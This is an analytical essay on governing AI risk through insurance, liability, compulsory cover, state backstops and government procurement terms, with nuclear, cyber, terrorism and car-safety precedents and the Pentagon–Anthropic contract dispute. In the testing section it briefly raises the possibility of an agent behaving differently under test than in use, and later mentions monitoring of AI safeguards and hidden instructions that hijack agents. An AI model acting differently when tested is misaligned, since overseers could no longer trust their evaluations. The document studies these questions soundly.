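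Insurers opened their files to the American Society of Anesthesiologists' Closed Claims Project, which studied what had gone wrong in malpractice cases and used the results to recommend safer practices. Insurers then cut premiums by 15% to 25% for doctors who adopted them. Anaesthesia deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s, and the share of claims involving death or permanent brain damage fell from 56% to 32%. Monitoring equipment also improved over the same period, and the project helped to spread its use.

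In all three cases, insurers shared the cost of research or testing that no single customer would have paid for. That fits Trout's exceptions for product accidents. The insurers mostly protected patients, car owners and buyers of electrical goods, so the cases are weaker evidence that insurers would protect strangers from an AI catastrophe. Supporters rely more on nuclear insurance to argue that they would.

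Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz make the sceptical case in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), though they accept that insurers sometimes reduce harm. According to Trout's summary of the sceptics' evidence, some insurers have failed to control moral hazard, charged too little to win customers, or helped policyholders avoid liability by ticking boxes and hiding information. Competition explains much of this. An insurer that demands an expensive safeguard may lose the customer to one that doesn't, and an insurer that pays for safety research cannot easily stop its rivals from benefiting.

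Both sides argue mainly from examples. Trout does not estimate the size of the effects in his model, so his framework can suggest where insurance might help but not how much.

### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the closest comparison to AI insurance, because it also covers complicated software that changes quickly. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argue that insurance will do little for AI safety. They point to cyber insurance, which they say has encouraged companies to complete checklists and protect themselves from lawsuits more than to improve their security.

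The evidence on secrecy comes from *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, an earlier paper by Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods based on interviews with more than 60 lawyers, investigators, insurers and others. After a breach, a company's lawyers often hire the technical investigators, because this helps keep the findings confidential if someone sues. Interviewees described lawyers who told investigators not to write a report or recommend improvements. Insurers are involved because they usually provide the list of approved lawyers. The interviews show how an insurer's wish to limit claims can stop a company, and everyone else, from learning what went wrong, but not how many later breaches this caused.

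Insurance may also attract criminals, because a hacker who knows that an insurer will pay the ransom has more reason to attack. Trout and colleagues accept that this makes crime harder for insurers to control than accidents, and that most scholars doubt cyber insurers have reduced harm.

Trout and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence on the other side. One is the loss ratio, the share of premiums that an insurer pays out in claims and related costs. Among the 20 largest American cyber insurance groups, the gap between the best and worst quartiles grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, as ransomware attacks surged. Trout and colleagues think that the best insurers were choosing customers more carefully and helping them to prevent attacks. Only help with prevention would reduce harm overall, and the loss ratio does not separate its effect from that of choosing safer customers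 or charging higher premiums.

The other evidence is a survey of German businesses, which found that cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years among insured businesses, compared with 250% across the economy. This is more relevant because it compares insured businesses with others. But the insured businesses may have been more careful to begin with, particularly if insurers had rejected those with poor security.

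The clearest success is multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity as well as a password. Cyber insurers came to treat it as a minimum requirement, but Trout and colleagues think insurers could have spread it much sooner. When insurers were competing hard for customers, underwriters had little power to insist on it. They gained that power after ransomware losses pushed up premiums in 2020 and 2021. If AI insurance develops in the same way, insurers may start demanding a safeguard only after its absence has caused large losses.

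### Whether direct testing makes AI different

Trout and colleagues reply that insurers can test AI systems directly instead of relying on questionnaires or old claims. A test measures the system being insured, whereas claims data describe older systems and average together companies with good and bad safeguards. When researchers tried to extract copyrighted texts from several developers' models, the results varied widely even though the models were similarly capable. The developers' safeguards seem to explain most of the variation, so an insurer that ran the same test could charge the more careful developers less.

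AI test results may also be easier for insurers to share and combine than details of cyber breaches, because a figure such as a hallucination rate does not help hackers or reveal anyone's personal data.

But cyber insurers could test their customers' systems too. Trout and colleagues describe red teaming as virtually identical to penetration testing, in which security experts try to break into a network. Even so, cyber insurers relied heavily on questionnaires, though they have more recently turned to automated scans, which are cheap enough for small customers. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that thorough AI underwriting currently takes too much work for many customers, and they hope to automate it. Whether insurers pay for good tests will probably depend on competition as much as on technology.

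Tests are also much better at measuring common failures than rare ones. If an agent completes 1,000 simulated conversations without a serious failure, the tester can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about 0.3% of the time. The bank's agent handles a million conversations a year, so a failure rate just under 0.3% could still mean up to about 3,000 serious failures. To show with the same confidence that the rate is no higher than the one claim per 100,000 conversations in the pricing example, the tester would need about 300,000 conversations without a failure. Software could run that many, but the result would be reliable only if the simulated customers behaved like real ones and the agent behaved the same way in tests as in use.

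Catastrophes are even harder, because they may involve thousands of agents interacting in ways that no test of a single agent would reveal. Trout and colleagues doubt that more than 50 people worldwide work full-time on failures of this kind, and they want insurers to fund more of the research.

Testing before release also doesn't solve the problem of secrecy after an accident. An AI developer's lawyers will have the same reasons as a hacked company's lawyers to keep investigators' findings confidential, and near misses are even easier to hide. Trout and colleagues concede that persuasion and voluntary reporting are unlikely to make developers reveal near misses that could damage their reputations. They conclude that governments will have to require some disclosure by law.

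## Cover for catastrophes: capacity, compulsory insurance and state backing

Insurers can charge a developer for catastrophic risk before any accident happens, but only for losses they can pay. In October 2026 Hindustan Times reported that Munich Re, which mainly insures other insurers, offered up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models. George Lewin-Smith, chief executive of the AI insurer Testudo, said that the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that cover on that scale doesn't exist.

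Trout estimates that insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company, based on the largest policies in any industry. Airlines and nuclear operators hold policies in the low billions, and some companies combine several policies. Insurers might cover $20 billion for a risk they understood well. The table compares these sums with the $200 billion loss from the earlier example.

| Source of money | Amount | Compared with a $200 billion loss |
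|---|---|---|
| **Munich Re's policy for AI errors** | Up to $50 million | 0.025% |
| **All the cover one company could buy, on Trout's estimate** | About $20 billion | 10% |
| **Anthropic's cash and short-term investments, June 2026** | $131.7 billion | 66% |
| **Surplus of all US property and casualty insurers, 2023** | About $1.1 trillion | 5.5 times the loss |

The surplus is what insurers own beyond what they expect to owe. It also has to back all their other policies, including those for houses, cars and factories, so it is less ample than it looks. Trout roughly estimates all that cover at $30 trillion to $45 trillion. Insurers that committed much of their surplus to one AI developer might be unable to pay claims after a bad hurricane.

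Anthropic's figures come from its stock market filing, as quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. In November 2026 the company raised about $105 billion more for itself, based on the share sales that Anthropic (2026) announced and the private placement reported in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Trout thought in 2025 that Anthropic probably could not pay $20 billion. It now can, although it has promised to spend around $450 billion on cloud computing over the next seven to ten years. For a developer this rich, insurance would add fairly little to what victims could collect. A better reason to require insurance is that someone outside the company would have to examine its systems.

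### What Anthropic told investors

In the registration statement it had to file before selling shares to the public, Anthropic warns that it may be unable to insure some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all. It says that after a catastrophic AI incident, "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have the capacity or expertise to cover the harm (quoted in National Law Review).

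Companies have good reason to list every risk they can think of, because investors can sue over any they leave out. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* cites Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs, as saying that long lists are common. The warning shows that Anthropic considers such a loss possible, but it is not an estimate of what insurers could pay.

Anthropic also disclosed that its insurance did not fully pay for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement and that it has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses with no upper limit, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). So its insurance already falls short for losses far smaller than a catastrophe.

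### Correlated losses and standard exclusions

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses for $10 million each, and each has a 1% chance of a claim in a given year. The insurer expects ten claims a year, or $100 million. If the claims are independent, the chance of more than 20 in a year is below 1 in 500, so $200 million is nearly always enough. Now suppose a third of the businesses use the same AI model. One fault in it could bring 333 claims at once, costing $3.3 billion.

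The expected loss could be the same in both cases, but the insurer needs far more capital in the second. Capital is scarce, and the Institute for Law & AI points out that volatile losses use up more of it. Three developers supply over 80% of the market, so an insurer cannot spread this risk by finding more customers.

Existing policies also exclude many of the worst cases. Trout thinks they almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) gives the failure of an AI system controlling critical infrastructure as an example of a loss in the hundreds of billions of dollars. If a foreign government used a model to attack a power grid, an insurer could cite the war exclusion as well as the infrastructure exclusion.

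Per-claim limits reduce cover further. In Trout's example, a company has a limit of $5 million per claim, and one data breach leads to 50 lawsuits. The insurer pays $5 million in total, because all 50 lawsuits arise from the same breach and count as one claim. Harm to thousands of people from one faulty model could also count as a single claim.

Bloomberg Law argues that most AI accidents would be severe but not catastrophic, and that businesses may be able to insure against them. One of its examples is an AI-enabled cyberattack that spreads through a shared vendor. But such an attack would also cause correlated losses across policyholders, so insurers may limit how much they cover.

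### What a premium could change

Suppose a developer has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $20 billion loss, and an insurer covers all of it. The pure premium, which is the expected cost of claims before the insurer adds its expenses and profit, is 0.1% of $20 billion, or $20 million a year. A precaution that halves the risk saves the developer $10 million a year.

By the end of October 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year, according to Khaleej Times. At that rate, the $10 million saving equals a little over an hour of revenue. It is also less than 1% of the $1.6 billion in adjusted operating income that WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports for the first half of the year.

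In the care model, $10 million is still the right reward. A developer that minimised its costs would take any precaution of this kind that cost less than that. But executives trying to release a model before a competitor might not notice the reward. If the possible loss exceeds the policy's $20 billion limit, the reward is also too small, as it was for the developer with only $20 billion in assets.

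The real premium would be higher because the insurer has to set capital aside. If it reserved $4 billion for this policy and its investors wanted an extra 5% a year for risking that money, the premium would rise by $200 million. Most of this charge would remain after the developer took the precaution, since the insurer might still have to pay $20 billion. So even an expensive policy can give a developer only a weak reason to become safer.

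The conditions of cover could matter much more than its price. Suppose the law forbids release without insurance, and an insurer will not cover a new model until it passes a month of tests. If the model would bring in $10 billion a year, the delay costs the developer about $830 million in revenue, more than 80 times what the precaution saves on the pure premium. The developer therefore has a strong reason to build a model that passes first time.

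If insurance is voluntary, a developer with over $100 billion can release the model uninsured. It might still want some cover for appearances. Hindustan Times reports that insurers sell policies to the major developers partly as a way to reassure regulators and investors, because the testing behind a policy serves as a rough audit. That gives the insurer some influence, but probably not enough to delay an important release.

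### Why insurance depends on liability

A liability insurer bases its premium on what the developer is likely to owe, which may be much less than the harm the developer is likely to cause. If courts would make the developer pay for only 10% of the $20 billion loss, the pure premium falls from $20 million to $2 million, and halving the risk saves the developer only $1 million.

Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, respond to a draft report to California's government which suggested that encouraging insurance could make companies bear the costs they impose on society. They reply that a company with no prospect of liability has no reason to buy liability insurance. They add that requiring insurance by law would not solve the problem, because without liability, premiums would not reflect the risk. They say gaps in existing law, new safe harbours,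 federal law that displaces state law, and weak enforcement could all weaken liability in this way.

This is right for liability insurance. A state could instead require policies that pay victims whether or not they could win a lawsuit, but the law would have to specify which harms qualify and who must pay for them, which would in effect create a new liability rule.

### Two designs for compulsory insurance

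Gabriel Weil proposes making the required cover increase with a system's dangerous capabilities. A model that could help plan a serious cyberattack would need more cover than a chatbot that could only answer questions about train times. If no insurer would cover a model at a price its developer could afford, the developer could not release it.

Insurers may refuse to cover a model because they do not understand a risk, but the proposal treats a refusal as a sign that the model is too dangerous. Insurers may also be too cautious, because they share the cost of an accident but get little of the benefit if a model helps to cure a disease. An insurance requirement far above $20 billion would ban even a safe model, while a lower one would leave the largest losses uninsured.

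Weil would deal with those losses through punitive damages for near misses. He and his co-authors expect that insurers may have to cover liability for near misses too. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, bars insurers from paying punitive damages. A developer there would have to pay the full amount itself, which avoids moral hazard but gives its insurer less reason to look for near misses.

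Trout prefers a "narrow, deep and restrictive" insurance requirement to a "broad, shallow and permissive" one. A broad requirement would cover routine accidents as well as catastrophes. Trout finds little evidence that developers neglect routine accidents or have trouble insuring them, so the law would create moral hazard without correcting much. A shallow requirement, with low limits, would do nothing about the losses that developers are most likely to ignore. A permissive requirement would let a developer insure itself through a captive, so no outsider would have to approve the risk.

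His narrow version would apply to a few major developers and to the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. He wants one specialised insurer to cover all of these developers, ideally a mutual (an insurer owned by its policyholders). A developer could not then switch to a less demanding insurer, and no rival insurer could copy the safety research that the mutual paid for.

The members of a mutual insurer pay for each other's accidents, so each has a reason to want the others to be careful. AI developers seem to have some reason to want this already. Anthropic warns in its filing that a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring "sweeping regulatory responses", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. But the members of a mutual would also own the company that inspected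 them, so they could agree to drop a safety test they all found inconvenient.

### The nuclear precedent

American nuclear power has had compulsory insurance since 1957, when Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. At the time, private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor, and companies would not build reactors without protection from larger claims. The government promised another $500 million and capped total liability at $560 million. In 1975 Congress began replacing the government's share with a pool funded by the operators.

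| Layer | Who pays | Amount for one accident |
|---|---|---|
| **First** | Commercial insurers, under a policy that each site must hold | $500 million |
| **Second** | The operators of all large reactors, charged after the accident | Up to about $166 million per reactor, or nearly $16 billion from about 95 reactors |
| **Above the cap** | Nobody automatically; Congress has undertaken to decide what more to do | No fixed sum |

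The policies cover claims against suppliers as well as the operator, and after a serious accident the companies give up most of their defences. The result is close to Trout's proposal that the developer alone should bear strict, limited liability for AI catastrophes.

The cap of roughly $16 billion is well below the cost of the worst accidents. Japan's government put the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster, including dismantling the plant, at more than 20 trillion yen, or close to $200 billion at the time of the estimate. An American operator would have no financial reason to care about damage above the cap, except damage to its own plant and business.

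The second layer may be the most useful for AI because it draws on the operators' money rather than insurers' limited capital. Five developers could raise $16 billion by paying $3.2 billion each, or $100 billion by paying $20 billion each. Anthropic and the largest technology companies could afford the higher sum, so the pool could pay several times what commercial insurers could. But it would be less dependable than the nuclear pool. With five members instead of about 95 reactors, the failure of one would matter more, and an AI catastrophe could wreck the finances of all five at once.

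### Whether insurers made reactors safer

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect each other's plants. They also created a mutual insurer, now called Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to members' own plants. The insurer required its members to belong to the institute, and poor inspection results could raise a plant's premium. The typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and about one by 1990.

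The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after the accident, and operators earn more when their reactors keep running, so nobody can say how much of the improvement was due to insurance. The history of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania suggests that private pressure needed the regulator's help. The institute had criticised the plant for years without much effect. In 1987 the commission shut it down after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute's criticism helped to force out the company's leaders only after the shutdown, as Joseph Rees describes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994).

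A more basic reason to doubt that a mutual would work as well for AI is that an AI catastrophe might leave the developer's own property intact. A meltdown that endangers the neighbours also destroys the operator's reactor. After Three Mile Island, insurers paid about $71 million for outsiders' claims and related legal costs, while cleaning up the plant cost about $1 billion. The nuclear mutual could therefore protect the public just by protecting its members' property. But if terrorists used an AI model to make a biological weapon, the developer's data centres would be unharmed, so an AI mutual would have a comparable reason to prevent this only if the law made developers pay the victims.

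### Whether anyone could price the risk

Insurers agreed to cover reactors in the 1950s with almost no accident data. Trout's supporters can fairly cite this against the claim that nobody can insure a new technology. But insurers can agree on a price without knowing whether it is right. Suppose five developers go ten years without a catastrophe. That record would be 95% likely if each developer had a 0.1% chance of causing one every year, and still 60% likely if the chance were 1%. An insurer could therefore charge a tenth of the correct price for a decade without noticing.

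An insurer that charges too little also collects premiums for years before it has to pay. If the eventual loss exceeds its assets, it is judgment-proof too. State regulators require insurers to hold enough capital for the risks they take, but they have no better record of AI catastrophes than insurers do.

Tests can show which of two developers is more careful, even if neither the tester nor the insurer knows the true odds of disaster. A mutual insurer could charge the more careful developer less and refuse cover to one that failed a basic test. Its conditions for cover would therefore be easier to defend than the exact size of its premiums.

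### What happened after 11 September 2001

Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American property insurers usually covered terrorism without naming it in their policies, much as most insurers now cover AI. The attacks cost insurers more than $30 billion. Reinsurers then stopped covering terrorism, and by early 2002 regulators in 45 states had let insurers exclude it.

Trout and colleagues warn that an AI catastrophe with $100 billion in direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if it caused a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew. They say that the loss of terrorism cover after the September 11 attacks "froze construction and grounded aviation", but the aviation example is overstated. The government grounded American aircraft on the day of the attacks for security reasons. Insurers did give airlines a few days' notice that they would cut war and terrorism cover,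 but governments stepped in and most flights continued.

Property developers reported billions of dollars in delayed or cancelled building projects, although many of these reports came from groups that wanted federal help. Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in November 2002. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Economic Impact of Federal Terrorism Reinsurance*, Jeffrey Brown, David Cummins and colleagues (2004) found that share prices mostly reacted negatively to the law in the industries it was supposed to help, including construction and property. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that a lack of insurance was badly holding those industries back, though share prices may also have reflected other news.

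Insurers are withdrawing from AI more gradually. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that insurance is "regulating by withdrawal" and that for many businesses an uninsurable activity is effectively prohibited. Anthropic's sales showed little sign of this. As AI exclusions spread, the number of its customers worth at least $100,000 a year rose from just over 1,500 at the end of 2025 to 11,900 by the end of September 2026. Many of those businesses may still have silent coverage, so the effect could come later, perhaps after a large loss.

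### Catastrophe bonds and a government backstop

By buying catastrophe bonds, investors could provide some of the money that insurers lack. They put up the money in advance and receive interest. If a specified disaster happens, the money goes towards the losses and the investors do not get it back. They cannot default because they have already paid.

Investors like these bonds partly because hurricanes and earthquakes have little to do with the stock market. An AI catastrophe would probably make technology shares fall, so investors would want more interest for the risk. The bond would also need a clear trigger. Anyone can check a hurricane's wind speed, but lawyers could argue for years about whether an AI system caused a blackout. Bondholders do not inspect laboratories, so a bond would do little for safety unless the interest on it fell when a developer became more careful.

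The government is the only institution that could cover losses in the trillions. Under the terrorism programme, the Treasury pays 80% of insured losses above each insurer's deductible, up to an annual limit of $100 billion for the programme as a whole. It charges nothing in advance and recovers some of the money afterwards through a surcharge on commercial policyholders. The programme would not cover losses caused by a rogue AI system acting by itself, because the law covers only attacks by people trying to coerce the public or the government.

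Some industry officials have asked for a federal backstop for AI liability, according to Hindustan Times. A free backstop would make the judgment-proof problem worse, since developers would stop worrying about losses that taxpayers had agreed to cover. Trout instead wants the government to charge premiums based on each developer's risk and spend the money on safety. For disasters that threaten human survival, he accepts that the premium would really be a tax that makes developers pay for the risk they create, rather than insurance.

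Weil and Arnold reject a tax on AI risk as impractical because nobody can measure the risk in advance. The same objection applies to Trout's government premiums and to the private premiums that Weil's own plan for compulsory insurance depends on. A rough charge might still be better than none. If the government charged $100 million a year for a risk that cost society $500 million, developers would pay too little, but they would still gain something by reducing the risk.

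Past backstops give little reason to expect a charge that even roughly reflects risk. Under the original nuclear scheme, the government charged $30 a year for each megawatt of a reactor's heat output, or $90,000 for a 3,000-megawatt reactor. The fee depended on the reactor's size, not on how safely its operator ran it. AI developers would have a strong interest in lobbying for a similarly low fee. Trout notes that insurers sometimes press for stricter safety rules to reduce their losses, but they could also do this by pressing for a lower cap on liability. Congress first adopted the nuclear cap for ten years, and in 2024 extended it to the end of 2065.

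Taxpayers might still have to pay after a disaster even if the government refuses to create a backstop. Governments often rescue victims and important companies, and a developer that expects this already has free cover. Trout calls the resulting drop in care "charity hazard". An explicit scheme could at least charge for the protection and attach conditions to it. The government could also promise to compensate victims but let the developer fail, so that its shareholders would still lose their whole investment.

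## Procurement: safety terms in purchase contracts

A buyer that wants a safer AI system can make a safeguard a condition of the sale and buy elsewhere if the seller refuses. It does not have to prove that anyone was careless or estimate the odds of a disaster. But this works only if the buyer wants the safeguard, and in 2026 the US Department of Defense wanted fewer restrictions than one developer was willing to accept.

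### From an invitation to bid to a working safeguard

Suppose a state agency wants an AI agent to handle unemployment claims, with a human official approving every rejection. The agency first issues a solicitation, the document that invites companies to bid. If the solicitation makes human approval mandatory, a developer whose agent cannot pause for an official has to add that feature or not bid. The agency then repeats the requirement in the contract, because a promise in a sales pitch may not bind the winning bidder.

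Next, the agency needs proof that the feature works. The developer's own statement is the weakest kind. An auditor's certificate is better if the audit covered this product. The agency learns most by testing the agent itself, before paying and again after each update. Finally, the contract needs a remedy, such as a right to withhold payment, suspend the system, or end the contract and recover the cost of a replacement.

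How well a remedy deters a breach depends on the buyer's chance of catching it. Suppose the approval step costs the developer $1 million a year, and losing the contract would cost it $5 million a year in profit. The developer saves money by quietly dropping the step unless there is at least a 20% chance that the agency will notice and end the contract. If the agency never tests the system, the clause gives the developer little reason to comply.

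Agencies also often buy from a reseller or systems integrator, which has no control over how the developer trains its model. A safety clause then binds the developer only if it "flows down", meaning that the contractor must put the same terms into its contracts with suppliers.

### When one buyer's terms reach other customers

A developer usually prefers to sell everyone the same model, because it has to test, secure and update each extra version. One buyer's safety term spreads to customers who never asked for it if selling that buyer's version to everyone would lose the developer less profit each year than maintaining a separate version would cost.

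Suppose a separate version for the government costs a developer $10 million a year. If the government wants detailed logs of an agent's actions, and providing them to all customers costs $3 million, the developer will provide them to everyone. If the government wants the agent to seek approval before every purchase, and applying this to everyone would drive away customers worth $50 million in profit, the developer will build a separate version. Terms about security, record-keeping and documentation are therefore more likely to spread to other customers than terms that make a product less convenient.

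The location of a safeguard also affects how easily a developer can remove it for a single customer. Switching off a filter outside the model is easy, but removing a behavior the model learned in training is harder and may require a different model.

Anthropic has a separate set of models for national security agencies, called Claude Gov. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how they differ from the commercial product. Anthropic's ordinary safeguards can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, but the monitoring in Claude Gov only records a risk score for each prompt, which Anthropic cannot see. By January 2026, the usage policy for defence customers also allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. Having a separate version let Anthropic relax its rules for one buyer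 only.

### Safety standards for government cars

In August 1964 Congress told the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, to set safety standards for the government's cars. In 1965 GSA published a list of 17 features it would require starting with the 1967 model year. They included padded dashboards, anchorages for seat belts, a backup braking system, and steering columns less likely to crush the driver's chest.

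The government bought only tens of thousands of vehicles a year in a market of more than nine million, but the big manufacturers made several of the features standard on their 1966 cars, and General Motors fitted energy-absorbing steering columns across its 1967 range. Charles Kahane, who evaluated the columns for the federal road safety agency in 1981, estimated that they cut drivers' risk of death in frontal crashes by about 12%.

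GSA deserves only part of the credit, because Senate hearings and Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* also put the industry under heavy pressure in 1965. In September 1966 Congress passed a law requiring safety standards for all new cars and told regulators to base the first ones on existing standards. Many of the rules that took effect in January 1968 drew on GSA's purchasing standards, which manufacturers were already preparing to meet.

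GSA did something similar with airbags. General Motors had sold about 10,000 cars with airbags in the mid-1970s and then stopped offering them. In the mid-1980s GSA ordered about 5,000 Ford Tempos with driver airbags, so Ford had a guaranteed buyer for its first batch. Ford soon offered the airbag to private customers. By 1990 Chrysler had made driver airbags standard on all the cars it built in the United States. But a 1984 regulation was already phasing in automatic crash protection, so airbags would probably have spread without the order, though perhaps more slowly. In 1991 Congress passed a law requiring airbags in all new cars by the 1998 model year.

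Most of these features protected the car's occupants, and private buyers had reason to want them too. One item on the 1965 list, a system to reduce exhaust emissions, clearly benefited people outside the car. Federal pollution rules made emission controls compulsory on new cars from the 1968 model year. A developer's other customers may likewise welcome a more reliable AI agent but have little interest in paying for a safeguard against harm to strangers.

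### US federal terms for AI

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the policies that agencies follow when they buy AI. Its April 2025 memorandum M-25-21 covers "high-impact" uses, where a system's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before using them, assess their impact, monitor them, keep them under human oversight and give people a way to appeal decisions. These duties fall on the agency, but it needs information from the seller to carry them out.

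A companion memorandum, M-25-22, specifies terms for agency contracts, such as a ban on sellers using non-public government data to train commercial models without consent. Neither memorandum covers national security systems. M-26-04, issued in December 2025, implements an executive order against what the administration calls "woke AI". It requires contract terms on truthfulness and ideological neutrality in large language models, and requires agencies to collect documents such as the seller's acceptable use policy.

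On 6 March 2026 GSA released a draft clause that would turn much of this into standard contract language. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* called it the most comprehensive attempt so far to define what AI contractors owe the government. Several terms in GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) could improve safety:

- An agent must summarise its intermediate steps so that officials can check them.
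- The contractor must report within seven days any change that weakens the system's guardrails in ways that affect its lawful use or performance.
- The government can test the live system at any time with its own benchmarks, including benchmarks for safety, and need not reveal the questions.

The secret tests are the most valuable of these, because a developer cannot train a model to pass questions it has never seen.

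The draft is weaker on what happens after a failure. Contractors must report incidents within 72 hours, but the definition of an incident comes from a 2014 information security law and mainly concerns threats to data and computer systems. If an agent gave an official dangerous advice, that might not count as an incident. The government could suspend a system that performed badly, but the contractor would have to pay to remove it only if the agency ended the contract over the neutrality and truthfulness principles, not over other safety failures.

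Privacy terms can also conflict with safety. Under the draft, a company's staff may look at government data only when strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to an incident. This protects confidential information but makes it harder for the developer to notice misuse.

One term in the draft called for fewer safeguards: the system "must not refuse" to produce outputs or conduct analyses because of the contractor's or developer's discretionary policies. The draft did not require anyone to retrain a model, so the term applied mostly to usage policies and filters, which are the easiest safeguards to remove.

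GSA had planned to add the clause to its main supply contracts that spring but postponed it, according to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). In June, GSA published a revision that dropped the right to use a system "for any lawful Government purpose", capped the contractor's liability for removal costs, and gave contractors a chance to fix a breach before losing the contract, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The revision was still a proposal, and GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) asked for comments by 3 August, before any further action.

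*GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) explains that the revised terms would reach developers that have no contract with the government. In theory, this would solve the reseller problem. However, PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, called the flow-down duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download. A contractor that downloads such a model may have no relationship with its developer and no way to make the developer sign an agreement.

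### State and European terms

Some states have their own rules. Since 2024, for example, California has required bidders to disclose any generative AI in what they offer and to complete a fact sheet about it, so that officials can assess the risk before signing a contract.

In the European Union, a network of public buyers supported by the European Commission published updated model clauses in March 2025, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. A supplier that signs the full version agrees to provide risk management, activity logs, human oversight, and help in explaining individual decisions. These terms closely follow the EU's AI Act, but buyers can voluntarily use them even where the law does not require them. The clauses leave payment and liability to the main contract, so a buyer that copies them without adding a remedy leaves out the last of the four steps.

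### What businesses ask for

A large company often begins a purchase with a security questionnaire. A bank might ask a developer where it stores data, who can read the bank's prompts, and how it tests for hidden instructions that could hijack an agent. The answers are easy to collect, and the bank may never check them. If the contract makes the answers binding, the developer has more reason to be accurate.

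Buyers may also ask for a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard published in December 2023. The certificate shows that an auditor has examined how the supplier manages AI, not that a particular model is safe. The supplier can choose which parts of its business the certificate covers, so the buyer should check that it covers the product being bought.

Some sellers offer indemnities. In September 2023 Microsoft promised to defend business customers sued for copyright infringement over the output of its Copilot assistants, and to pay any damages, provided the customers had used the assistants' built-in guardrails and filters. The promise gives Microsoft a reason to build better filters and customers a reason to leave them on, so copyright owners may benefit from a term they did not negotiate.

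But contracts often cap the seller's liability, commonly at the fees from the previous 12 months. If a business pays $100,000 a year for an agent that causes a $5 million loss, the seller owes at most 2% of the loss. The business has to insure the rest, bear it, or pay for a higher cap.

Contracts can also require the seller to carry insurance, and the insurer may do its own audit. Insurers can now exclude generative AI from general liability policies, so a certificate of insurance is less reassuring than it used to be. A careful buyer needs to read the policy itself or ask for written confirmation that it covers AI losses.

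Small buyers have little chance of winning any of these terms from the few developers that dominate the market. Their main leverage is to delay buying. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60% of business leaders admitted slowing their adoption of AI because they worried about errors and malfunctions. Trout and colleagues also want governments to recognise private safety standards in procurement requirements, which would give smaller buyers a ready-made test to copy. This recognition would also increase demand for the standard that Trout's employer sells.

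### Whom the terms protect

| Term | Main beneficiary | Effect on the others |
|---|---|---|
| **No training on the buyer's data** | The buyer | Also protects the privacy of people in the buyer's files |
| **Notice of security incidents** | The buyer | Outsiders benefit if the buyer warns them or stops an attack |
| **Tests for false or biased answers** | The buyer's users | They also spare the buyer complaints and lawsuits |
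| **Human review and a right of appeal** | People whose cases the buyer decides | They slow the buyer down |
| **Copyright indemnity** | The buyer | Copyright owners benefit if the seller improves its filters |
| **Required liability insurance** | The buyer | Outsiders with a valid claim are more likely to collect |
| **Limits on surveillance or weapons use** | Outsiders | They restrict what the buyer can do |

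Terms near the top of the table serve the buyer's own interests. The buyer has less reason to ask for the last term, and in the Pentagon dispute the seller insisted on it.

### The Defense Department and Anthropic

Anthropic worked with the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, without much trouble until late 2025. Anthropic's usage policy barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. While those limits were in force, the department gave the company a top-secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

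That autumn the department told Anthropic to accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put similar wording in all its contracts for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI could do.

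The department also had serious arguments. Hegseth said no vendor should hold a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call the company in real time to request an exception. A commander in a crisis could hardly rely on that. There is also a democratic argument that elected officials, not companies, should decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool.

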